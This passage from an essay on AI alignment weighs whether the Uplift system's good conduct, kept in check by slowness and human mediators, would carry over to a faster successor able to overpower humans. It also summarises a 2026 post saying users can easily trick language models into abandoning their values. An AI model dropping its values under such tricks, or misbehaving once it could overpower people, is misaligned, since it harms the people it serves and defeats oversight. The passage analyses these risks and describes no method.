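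His biggest worry about the plan is that these instincts may produce good behaviour only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives among humans and can't overpower them. Uplift met those conditions better than most imaginable AGIs, because it ran slowly, couldn't scale and depended on human mediators. Atreides blames these limits for Uplift's modest output, but they may also have kept it well behaved. Even if it behaved impeccably for two and a half years, that would be little evidence of how its faster, scalable successor would behave.

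The second piece, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that conveying human values to a machine has become tractable. A decade earlier, nobody knew how to define a goal such as happiness in code. Language models learn what the word means from how people use it, and developers can then train them on examples of good behaviour or on principles written in plain English. If this is right, Atreides was too quick to treat an emotional architecture as the way to give machines human values, because they have learned at least some of those values from ordinary text.

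The author calls the problem tractable but not solved. Besides getting values into a system, developers have to choose the right ones, keep them from being overwritten and make them hold in unfamiliar situations. Users can still trick language models into abandoning their values fairly easily. These models also present the easiest version of the problem, according to the post, because they have little long-term memory and their values need to last only until the conversation ends. Uplift was supposed to remember everything and revise its own goals as it learned. Its values would have had to survive every revision, so good behaviour in its first year would not guarantee good behaviour in its third.
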